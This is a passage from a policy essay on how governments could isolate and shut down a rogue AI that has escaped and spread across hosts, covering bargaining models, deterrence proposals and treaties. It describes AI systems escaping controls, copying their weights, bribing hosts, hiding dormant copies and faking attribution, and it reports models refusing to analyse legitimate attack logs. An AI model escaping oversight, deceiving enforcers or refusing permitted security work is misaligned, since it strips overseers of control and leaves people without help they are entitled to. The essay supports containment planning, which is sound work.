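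*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives the solution. Winning is worth D to the defender and A to the attacker, and there are n fronts. If D is at least (n − 1)A, the defender always fights, and its chance of holding every front is (D/(A + D))ⁿ. If D is smaller, the defender sometimes gives up and spends nothing, and its average gain is zero. The table shows how a defender fares when D is 100 and A is 1.

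| Fronts | Chance that the defender holds them all | Defender's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98 |
| 5 | 95% | 90 |
| 20 | 82% | 66 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.4 |
| 200 | 18% | 0 |

Clark and Konrad found that even an advantage at every front does not save the defender if there are enough fronts.

With 20 possible hosts, an enforcer would always fight if it valued the AI's isolation at least 19 times as much as the AI valued survival. Rich governments could probably meet that condition against an AI that had just escaped. If the possible hosts also included 5,000 companies and criminal groups, the ratio would have to be about 5,000.

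Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assume instead that whichever side commits more to a target always wins it. This is closer to bidding for a host, which would take the better offer. Under this rule, the attacker strikes at most one target, chosen at random, while the defender protects either all of them or none. A strong defender can often deter any attack. If winning is worth 100 times as much to the defender as to the attacker and there are 20 targets, the attacker stays away 80 per cent of the time.

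Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University, using four targets. In one version spending buys only a chance of winning, and in the other the higher spender always wins. Defenders stood to win 200 tokens, and attackers either 40 or 80. Attackers playing for 40 won 51 per cent of games in the chance version, even though defenders had five times as much to gain. Attackers playing for 80 won 68 per cent of games in both versions. Defenders facing that larger prize protected no targets in 12 per cent of games in the chance version and 30 per cent in the other.

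Kovenock and Roberson also consider a case that favours the defender, in which it needs to hold only one target in each group. Each of a rogue AI's hosts resembles such a group, because an enforcer has to block only one of the AI's essential needs there. Suppose the enforcer has an independent 80 per cent chance of blocking each of three needs (chips, power and money) at any host. It then has an 85 per cent chance of isolating the AI from all 20 hosts. If it could try to block only one need at each host, that chance would be about 1 per cent.

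Committing money early can also help. *How to preempt attacks in multi-front conflict with limited resources* (Konrad and Morath, 2022) studies a contest on two fronts in which one side has already paid for a fixed budget and the other buys forces as it needs them. The side with the fixed budget is certain to win both fronts if that budget is at least half the total value of winning. Money that governments set aside before an escape might therefore deter an AI better than money they still had to raise, although the two-front result may not extend to 20 fronts.

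If governments act separately, the order may matter. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, models players who can each neutralise some raiders before a raid. In this model, raids are fewest when the least attractive targets decide first.

### Why the last host could charge more

When many hosts are willing to take the AI, it doesn't have to pay any of them much. Each host that withdraws strengthens the bargaining position of those that remain.

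In another invented example, survival is worth 20 billion dollars to the AI, and a host would accept anything over 1 billion. If the talks fail, the AI can try the other possible hosts, each of which has a 50% chance of taking it in. The AI and the host split the gain from a deal equally. For simplicity, the example ignores what the AI would have to pay another host.

| Other possible hosts | What the AI loses on average if talks fail, in billions | Price the host gets, in billions |
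|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 10.5 |

The AI would have the same problem with its last supplier that a payer has with the last government it needs to buy out. This would help the host but make the enforcer's job harder, because the punishment of 8 billion that offset an offer of 5 billion would not offset one of 10.5 billion. To outweigh anything the AI might be willing to pay, the enforcer would need an expected punishment of 19 billion, which means an actual punishment of 38 billion if the chance of detection is 50%.

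Other changes would help the enforcer. It would have only one host left to watch, so its chance of detecting support for the AI should rise. If detection were certain, a punishment of 19 billion would be enough. The last host would also know that its refusal would isolate the AI, so it would weigh its full stake when deciding. That stake might be larger than before because the whole AI would be on its territory, whereas the last country in Barrett's model of disease had little left to fear once the others had removed most of its risk.

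### What would limit the AI's bids

Losing money would reduce what the AI could offer its hosts. If it had 20 billion dollars and the enforcer froze three quarters of it, its highest cash bid would fall to 5 billion, which a punishment of 8 billion could again outweigh. The law does not recognise an AI as a person, so the AI would probably have to hold its money through people or companies, and they might keep it. Services are harder to take away, because an AI with no money could still offer to write software or break into a rival's network.

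A host would also have to believe the AI's promises, and it has good reasons not to. Mohseni applies an argument from the study of war that a party growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. An AI that needs a host's electricity this year may not need it in five years. A host that foresees this has a reason to hand over the AI early, while the host can still switch it off. Mohseni also cites the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argues that poor information and unreliable commitments are unusually likely between humans and AIs.

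In Mohseni's model, an AI that does not care about humans can still make a deal that benefits both sides, but only while it depends on them enough. Suppose humans need 30 per cent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and a smaller share is enough to keep them supplying what the AI needs. Such a deal is then possible only if the AI would be less than 70 per cent as productive without human support. The model treats humanity as one party, but an individual host would be easier to replace and could lose the protection of being needed much sooner, unless it was the only host left.

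Even a small risk of betrayal could make a host refuse. A host that expected to lose 50 billion dollars if the AI turned on it would do better to refuse an offer of 5 billion if the chance of betrayal was above 8 per cent. This assumes, as before, that the host has a stake of 1 billion in containing the AI, and that there is no payment or punishment.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, gives reasons why a host might accept anyway. An AI that expects to live off people's output for a long time gains by leaving them productive, much as a patient dictator avoids ruining the country. People can also force the AI to pay in advance by refusing to produce more than they need for themselves, because it cannot steal what does not exist yet.

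Payment in advance would remove much of the host's need to trust the AI. If the AI paid for each month's electricity in advance, the host would risk little by supplying it. Distrust is a bigger obstacle to a military alliance or a promise of future research, because the host must wait longer for its reward. But an AI that only wanted to survive could get by with monthly payments.

AI may also be able to make some promises more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe the party making it will follow through, and suggests that AI agents could carry out promises with complicated conditions. For example, a host could inspect a program meant to release payments automatically. The host would still have to be sure that this program was the one running and that other copies of the AI would not interfere with it.

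Distrust would probably deter most hosts, but containment would fail if even one accepted the AI's offer. That host might be a government about to lose a war or a short-sighted criminal group.

An enforcer could also try to make a deal with the AI itself, which would mean paying one party instead of 20. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concludes that deals between developers and a misaligned AI are most useful if the AI is unlikely to be able to take over, wants things that are cheap to provide, and trusts the developers enough to accept reasonable offers. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* lists money and computing power as possible rewards, and reports that experts disagree about whether the idea is worth considering. A deal would be harder to reach after an escape, because the AI would have little reason to trust the people hunting it. Paying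 it would also give other AIs a reason to escape.

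## Could an enforcer cut off an AI that is already running in many countries?

If the hosts won't give up a rogue AI and nobody trusts it enough to make a deal, an enforcer can try to shut it down directly. That takes six steps:

1. Notice that an AI is operating outside anyone's control.
2. Attribute its acts to it, and not to a government or a criminal gang.
3. Find every copy.
4. Reach each site, in person or over a network.
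5. Cut off the copy there.
6. Confirm that no copy remains.

The enforcer has to notice the AI and attribute its acts only once, but it must find, reach and cut off each copy separately.

### Noticing the AI and attributing its acts

An incident in July 2026 showed how long the first two steps can take, even for the company that built the AI. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, and had tried to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models bypassed the company's controls and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

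| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reaching the internet and using an improvised message board |
| 5 to 8 July | Security staff who do not know the board's significance wipe it during a repair, and the agents set up another |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents find Hugging Face passwords and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
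| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether the attack affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI works out that its own agents were responsible |

While Hugging Face was investigating, two Anthropic models refused to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead, and ended the attack two days after detecting it.

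OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that staff must now pause an agent's activity after an alarm unless they find within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Monitoring can still miss a lot. When Anthropic tested its own system for a report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the system missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

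The later steps were fairly easy for OpenAI because the agents were working from its own tests, so it could stop the tests and quarantine the main model's weights. An enforcer facing copies in many countries would not have those options.

Attribution also affects whom the enforcer treats as an ally. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times from spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, participants played the president's senior national security advisers.

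At the start, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the participants had to recommend a response without knowing who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread worldwide and begun taking over factories. Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

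| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

An enforcer that wrongly blamed China would be preparing to fight a country whose help it needed. A rogue AI that understood this would have a reason to make its attacks look as if they came from China.

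The participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

They wanted several things the government lacked or might not have ready: a fast way to analyse an unfamiliar AI, targeted ways to shut down robots and other connected machines, backups for finance, food and health care, and communications they could trust. They also wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread so far, partly because in the scenario the AI was already everywhere before they learned it existed.

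### Why one missed copy matters

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) reports that AI models have copied their weights to outside servers in tests. A rogue AI that kept doing this could have many copies before anyone identified it.

If the AI has 100 copies and the enforcer has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only 37 per cent. If the enforcer also has a 99 per cent chance of reaching each copy it finds, and the same chance of cutting off each copy it reaches, the chance of cutting off all 100 falls to 5 per cent. The search therefore remains a weakest-link problem, however powerful the enforcer is.

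Finding any single copy is a best-shot problem, though, because only one searcher has to find it. Suppose three agencies each have an independent 80 per cent chance of finding a given copy. Together they have a 99.2 per cent chance of finding that copy and a 45 per cent chance of finding all 100. With five agencies, the chance of finding all 100 rises to 97 per cent. Real agencies would do worse, because a well-hidden copy would be hard for all of them to find, but they would still gain by searching separately and sharing what they found.

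Early counts are also likely to be too low. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that the July incident affected more outside organisations than OpenAI first said. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, Anthropic then reviewed its tests and found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other companies.

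### What a surviving copy could do

A surviving copy on a single eight-chip server couldn't train a more capable successor, but it could earn money, rent more chips and hire people. If each copy earned enough to pay for another one every month, there would be about 1,000 copies after ten months.

A sweep that misses even one copy may therefore only buy time, but repeated sweeps could do more. Suppose the number of copies grows by a factor of m between sweeps, and each sweep removes a share f of them. The number then falls over time if m(1 − f) is less than 1, which means:

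f > 1 − 1/m

This is the formula for the critical vaccination level, with m in place of R₀. The table shows the results if the copies double every week.

| Time between sweeps | Growth between sweeps | Share each sweep must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 weeks | 4 times | 75% |
| 4 weeks | 16 times | 94% |
| 8 weeks | 256 times | 99.6% |

Speed can matter more than thoroughness. An enforcer that removed 80 per cent of the copies every two weeks would eventually eliminate the AI, while one that removed 99 per cent every eight weeks would face more copies each time.

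But the formula assumes that all copies are equally easy to find and remove. A copy in a country that kept the enforcer out could survive every sweep and restart the growth, much as polio persists where vaccinators can't go from house to house. A copy switched off and stored on a drive could also survive, without using any chips or electricity.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If governments lifted their emergency measures before neutralising the AI, dormant copies might restart and put governments back roughly where they started. Keeping some restrictions indefinitely would certainly prevent this, and replacing the affected networks and computers would almost certainly do so. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would accept burdens this heavy unless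 the damage had already come close to threatening human survival.

The enforcer would also struggle to confirm success, because a dormant AI looks the same as one that no longer exists. Suppose there is an even chance that one copy remains after the last sweep, and that a remaining copy would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself each month. The chance that a copy remains would still be 22 per cent after a year of silence and 7 per cent after two. If the AI is deliberately waiting for governments to relax, silence is much weaker evidence that it is gone.

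Only complete isolation would therefore end the threat for good, since anything less would keep the AI small only while the sweeps continued.

### Three measures with global reach

An enforcer that couldn't find the AI's copies might instead attack what they all depend on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. It assumes an extreme case, in which the AI has spread worldwide or soon will, and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat.

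The most drastic measure is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At the peak field strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the field to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. The pulse might disrupt the AI more by damaging the power grid than by damaging the computers directly.

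Each explosion would expose only about 100,000 square kilometres to more than three quarters of the peak field. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The enforcer would also have to wait between explosions for the atmosphere to recover, and it is not known how long that would take.

Without advance agreement, the pulse would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear states, and they might retaliate. Even if they didn't, people would lose the electricity, computers and communications they needed to deal with any surviving copies of the AI. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable.

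An internet shutdown would be less destructive. It would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from working together. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
- **Names.** The domain name system turns website names into numerical addresses. Only 12 organisations run the servers at the top of it, nine of them American and the others Swedish, Dutch and Japanese. If all the servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
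- **Cables.** Disabling 10 to 20 major exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, private lines and the remaining cables.

None of these would remove a single copy of the AI, because a program can keep running on a disconnected machine. People would have to hunt for the copies without the internet, while banks, traffic control and public safety systems struggled to function. Vermeer warns that the pulse could provoke nuclear retaliation, but a nuclear state might also suspect an attack if its military networks suddenly failed.

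The remaining measure is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, though they are still highly speculative. A hunter could use entire data centres, while the rogue AI might have to run on whatever chips it could find.

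The hunter's main weakness is that it may not be possible to make it both effective and safe. A tightly controlled hunter might lose to an AI with no such limits, but with more freedom it might escape human control too. Digital vermin could also be hard to remove afterwards, and a built-in off-switch would give the rogue AI something to attack. Sending either into another country's computers without permission would be a cyberattack, which that country might treat as an act of war.

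Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. These do much less damage, but they require knowing where the AI is and usually need the cooperation of whoever controls the site.

### Acting alone or with the host's help

A cooperative host government can demand a cloud company's records, send in investigators and have the company switch off a few machines. An enforcer acting without that government's permission has to work out from outside which machines to target before it can hack or bomb them. Remote off-switches would work only on chips fitted with them.

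The chances in the first three rows below are invented, and the other rows follow from them.

| | Enforcer alone | With the host's help |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a copy | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of reaching it once found | 60% | 99% |
| Chance of cutting it off once reached | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of completing all three steps | 38% | 93% |
| Chance of clearing 20 sites in one sweep | Almost none | 24% |
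| Fastest growth between sweeps that it could reverse | 1.6 times | 14 times |

Even with every host's help, the first sweep would probably miss part of the AI. But an enforcer with help could repeat the sweep and leave less of the AI running each time, while one acting alone would face more of it each time if the AI doubled between sweeps. If one of the 20 sites were in a hostile country and the other 19 hosts helped, the chance of clearing all 20 at once would fall from 24 to 10 per cent.

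Gruetzemacher similarly argues that if copies of an AI had spread widely, no single nation could manage a major incident effectively without either getting other countries' cooperation or violating their sovereignty. If an enforcer depends on host countries to find the copies, isolating the AI is still not a best-shot problem, though the enforcer may make the cooperating countries much more effective.

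### When to act

Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures shut down parts of the network or whole groups of data centres. Class 2 measures shut down power and industrial production, and would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. Governments should move to a higher class only when the damage from the AI is at least comparable to the damage the measure would do.

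Accidents and hostile AIs need different controls. If several AI systems get into a harmful feedback loop by accident, an automatic circuit-breaker can separate them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. A hostile AI would adapt, so governments would need to escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they had confirmed it was safe to lift.

If an AI spreads quietly, it could be a mistake to wait until the damage is proportionate to the response. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines a catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars of damage. An AI could spread to many countries without doing either. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable AI has not yet set up backups, and a small, targeted response would have the best chance of working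 then.

Evidence that an AI was copying itself or hiding might therefore be a better trigger than a death toll. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues have since proposed a scale from 0 to 5 based partly on the AI's behaviour. Its warning signs include avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission, and evidence of strategic concealment is one sign of level 4.

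### What governments would have to build first

As with help for weaker governments, most of the preparation for direct action would have to come before an escape.

| Step | What they would need beforehand |
|---|---|
| Notice | Monitoring at AI and cloud companies, and a duty to report escapes within hours |
| Attribute | A standing team of AI and security experts, AI tools that will read attack logs, and a channel between rival governments |
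| Find | A register of large chip sites, and a quick way to share technical traces of the AI |
| Reach | Laws and agreements that let investigators into a site the same day |
| Cut off | Physical switches that the AI cannot override, and plans for isolating one site or region |
| Confirm | A "safe mode" for restarting machines, and an agreed test for lifting restrictions |

Investigators would also need communications that worked during an internet shutdown.

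Some governments have begun preparing for AI emergencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site. The Future Society, a nonprofit, says that California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents. It adds that no American agency can verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them, and that the federal government has no plan for responding when an AI becomes dangerously capable.

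The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in 2026, would require leading AI companies to be able to throttle or shut down their models in an emergency. That would help with models on the companies' own systems, but not with copies elsewhere. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced the same year, would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. If the copies doubled every week, there could be twice as many by the time the department received a report.

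Leaders may hesitate to order a shutdown that they expect to kill people. Gruetzemacher argues that backup supplies of food, medicine and power would make them more willing to act, and might even deter an AI that was weighing its chances of success. Researchers have studied how to feed people after infrastructure collapses, but Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on their findings.

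## Who could be the enforcer, and would other states accept it?

Few governments would willingly let a foreign power switch off machines on their territory, even in an emergency. But an enforcer hunting for copies of a rogue AI in many countries needs those governments' help, so who the enforcer is matters as well as how strong it is. The table gives a rough judgement of the four main candidates.

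| Candidate | Reach | Willingness | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | Strong where firms need dollars or American chips, weak in China, Russia and North Korea | High if the AI threatens Americans, lower if the host is a friend | Low outside its alliances |
| The United States and China together | The widest | Depends on trust between rivals in a crisis | Higher, though smaller states would have little say |
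| A wider coalition | Good access to members' territory, but only a few could use force | Members may wait for one another | Higher still |
| An international body with delegated force | Whatever its members lend it | Slow, and open to vetoes | Highest on paper |

The United States comes closest to being able to act alone. It would have most trouble stopping countries that have little left to lose from American pressure, and China could help with these. China handles most of North Korea's foreign trade, for example. Suppose the United States could stop eight hosts in ten and China could stop half of the rest. In the earlier example of 200 parties that each refuse with probability 0.99, the chance of complete isolation would rise from 67 per cent with the United States alone to 82 per cent with both.

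But Barnett warns that open conflict between the two would rule out even basic diplomacy on AI and push both to build more advanced systems. Barnett also thinks leaders may be unwilling to commit to using force, though leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably follow through.

A wider coalition could include the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which control essential steps in making chips. It could also send investigators from countries that a wary host state trusts more than either superpower.

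No international body has an army of its own. When the UN Security Council authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait in 1990, member states supplied the troops, most of them American. An international enforcer that relied on troops from member states would therefore be approving action by strong states, and it could do so only as quickly as its voting rules allowed.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

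*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known proposal for using force against dangerous AI, argues that the major powers will restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. This doesn't require any of the candidates above to be in charge.

Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a rival builds it and keeps control, the rival may be able to dominate everyone else. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger anyway. Either way, other states have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The authors call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

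1. Spy on the developer's messages, staff phones and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project covertly, for example by corrupting training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack openly over networks, by deleting code or disabling the cooling or the power supply.
4. Strike the data centre or its power station with missiles or other weapons.
5. Attack many data centres, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

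The authors think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage in other ways. Burying a data centre to protect it could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. To keep the standoff stable, the authors want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another, build data centres far from cities, allow inspections and agree not to fortify their projects.

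### The critics and the replies

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, the launch of a weapon. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) argues that AI progress has no such trigger, so a state can move towards superintelligence in steps that each seem too small to justify an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that there is a usable red line, the point when a large fleet of AIs starts designing its successors without human help. It also argues that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

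A red line also has to leave time to react. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that AIs might go from designing their successors to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest this would take months to years. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the scheme as proposed does not meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

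States may also be unable to see what their rivals are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the scheme's proponents admit. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to keep inspectors out.

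Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND raised what may be the hardest problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its AI project, and a state that ignores the threat and is sabotaged loses nothing more. Suppose a project would cost 10 to finish and be worth 100 if it succeeded. If sabotage is the only penalty, the state does better to continue unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This partly concedes the point, since it describes a way to slow a determined state but not stop it. They also doubt that any state would press on whatever the consequences.

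Identifying who carried out an attack, which worries Wildeford and Delaney, matters less for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it can work even if nobody knows who the saboteur was.

The scheme is much less useful against a rogue AI that is already running. Deterrence works on a government that can cancel its own project, and sabotage works on large, hot, conspicuous data centres. Neither would work against an AI on a single server. Keeping the largest data centres easy to sabotage would help an enforcer if a rogue AI were running in one of them, but it might also make those data centres easier for the AI to hijack.

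### Treaties, inspectors and shared off-switches

The alternative is to agree on rules first and use force only against those who break them. Belfield would start with an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that sets safety standards, checks each country's regulation of its most advanced AI and helps to share the benefits. The Secure Chips Agreement described earlier would give the agency its power, because countries without certified regulation could not import the best chips. A partnership between the United States and its allies could take over the largest training runs, and agreements with adversaries would be the last stage.

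The enforcement Belfield describes depends on the largest training runs staying enormous. By 2030 such a run might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, so regulators could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made such large data centres unnecessary.

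MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes much further. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility.

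If a member suspected cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. An Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself.

The draft allows force more readily. If there is credible evidence that anyone is developing or deploying superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which include hacking, seizing chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, the member should first try sanctions, travel bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council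 reviews the action afterwards.

These terms apply to countries that never joined. A member can leave on a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still face attack if it tries to build superintelligence. The exit rules are this strict partly because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The draft lets a single member act without waiting for a vote, so it comes closer than Belfield's plan to making the ban a best-shot problem. It could also protect an enforcer from some of the political consequences of acting if the promise not to retaliate held, but no treaty can guarantee that a country will keep that promise while missiles are hitting its data centres.

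A 2026 multi-sovereign version of MAIM tries to combine a strong institution with checks on its power. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power at a few secure, remote sites and monitor how people used the AIs there. As a check on the organisation, a minority of perhaps 30 per cent of its members could switch off the chips, and a state with the necessary weapons could attack a site as a last resort. With 20 members, any six could order a shutdown, so a dangerous project would need 15 members to protect it.

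The low threshold makes it hard for one great power to shield its own AI, but six members could also shut down systems everyone else depends on. The bigger obstacle is getting the United States and China to hand over their best chips.

| Proposal | Main target | Strongest measure | Likely use against a rogue AI on one small server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage (MAIM) | A rival's largest AI projects | Missile strikes and wider attacks | Little, because someone would have to find the server |
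| Belfield's institutions | The largest training runs | Refusing to supply chips | Little until the server wears out |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Military action | Little, unless the AI is superintelligent or tries to train a successor |
| Multi-sovereign version | Advanced development, and the use of AI at shared sites | Off-switches, then strikes by individual states | Some, if the server's chips have off-switches |

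All four would mainly control how people build AI. They might make an escape less likely, and their registers and inspectors would help in a search. But eight H200 chips, few enough to go unmonitored under the draft treaty, can run the largest openly available models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments have to control the running of AI as well as the training, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

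### Bostrom's argument for global enforcement

The best-known argument for monitoring of that kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories. If anyone could have made one at home from sand, Bostrom argues, civilisation would probably not have survived.

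The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Three features define that condition:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
- The world cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states.
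- People's motives vary so widely that someone would use a destructive technology.

Bostrom concludes that surviving a black ball might take extremely effective policing within countries and strong global governance. His extreme example is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officers intervene if someone appears to be building a forbidden weapon. He does not recommend building it, and says the hypothesis is a reason for such measures, but other reasons might outweigh it.

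A rogue AI that could run on a few chips would fit the argument well, because one willing host among millions of people would be enough. But the less hardware it needed, the more of daily life an enforcer would have to watch. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips required for training. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers could therefore eventually become dangerous to leave unmonitored, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it worked. This is part of their case for restricting AI research now.

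The obvious objection is that an authority powerful enough to stop every host of a rogue AI could also suppress all its opponents. Economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 essay "The Totalitarian Threat" argues that freer and richer countries outside past dictatorships helped weaken them. A world government would have no such countries outside it. Bostrom accepts that stronger surveillance and global governance could make a permanent tyranny more likely.

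Scher and colleagues admit that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is worse, because superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. They suggest limiting the monitors' authority to narrow purposes and making several countries share control of it. Their comparison is a reasonable argument for banning superintelligence, but a weaker one for permanent surveillance to catch an AI that might be much less dangerous.

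### When the enforcer is compromised

The candidates with the most reach are also among the most likely places for a rogue AI to start, which weakens the assumption made so far that the enforcer would be fighting the AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, came from an American company. An AI that escaped inside the enforcer's territory would be near the world's largest stocks of chips, and the company that built it might have political reasons to play down the problem.

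The AI could also be running inside the enforcer's armed forces. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen without a coup, with each military delegating more decisions to AI because a force without it would lose. Eventually, removing the AI would leave the country exposed to rivals who still had theirs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Soviet "dead hand" system, built to launch nuclear weapons if commanders had been killed, as a precedent for automating even launch decisions. It also warns that officials may rely too heavily on AI's judgement in a crisis.

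An AI wouldn't need to control any weapons if it could mislead the people who did. Wildeford and Delaney point out that an advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications. A fooled enforcer could attack a country whose help it needed, as the RAND exercise suggested with China. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about attribution no longer applies here, because an enforcer cannot cut off a running AI without knowing which machines it is on.

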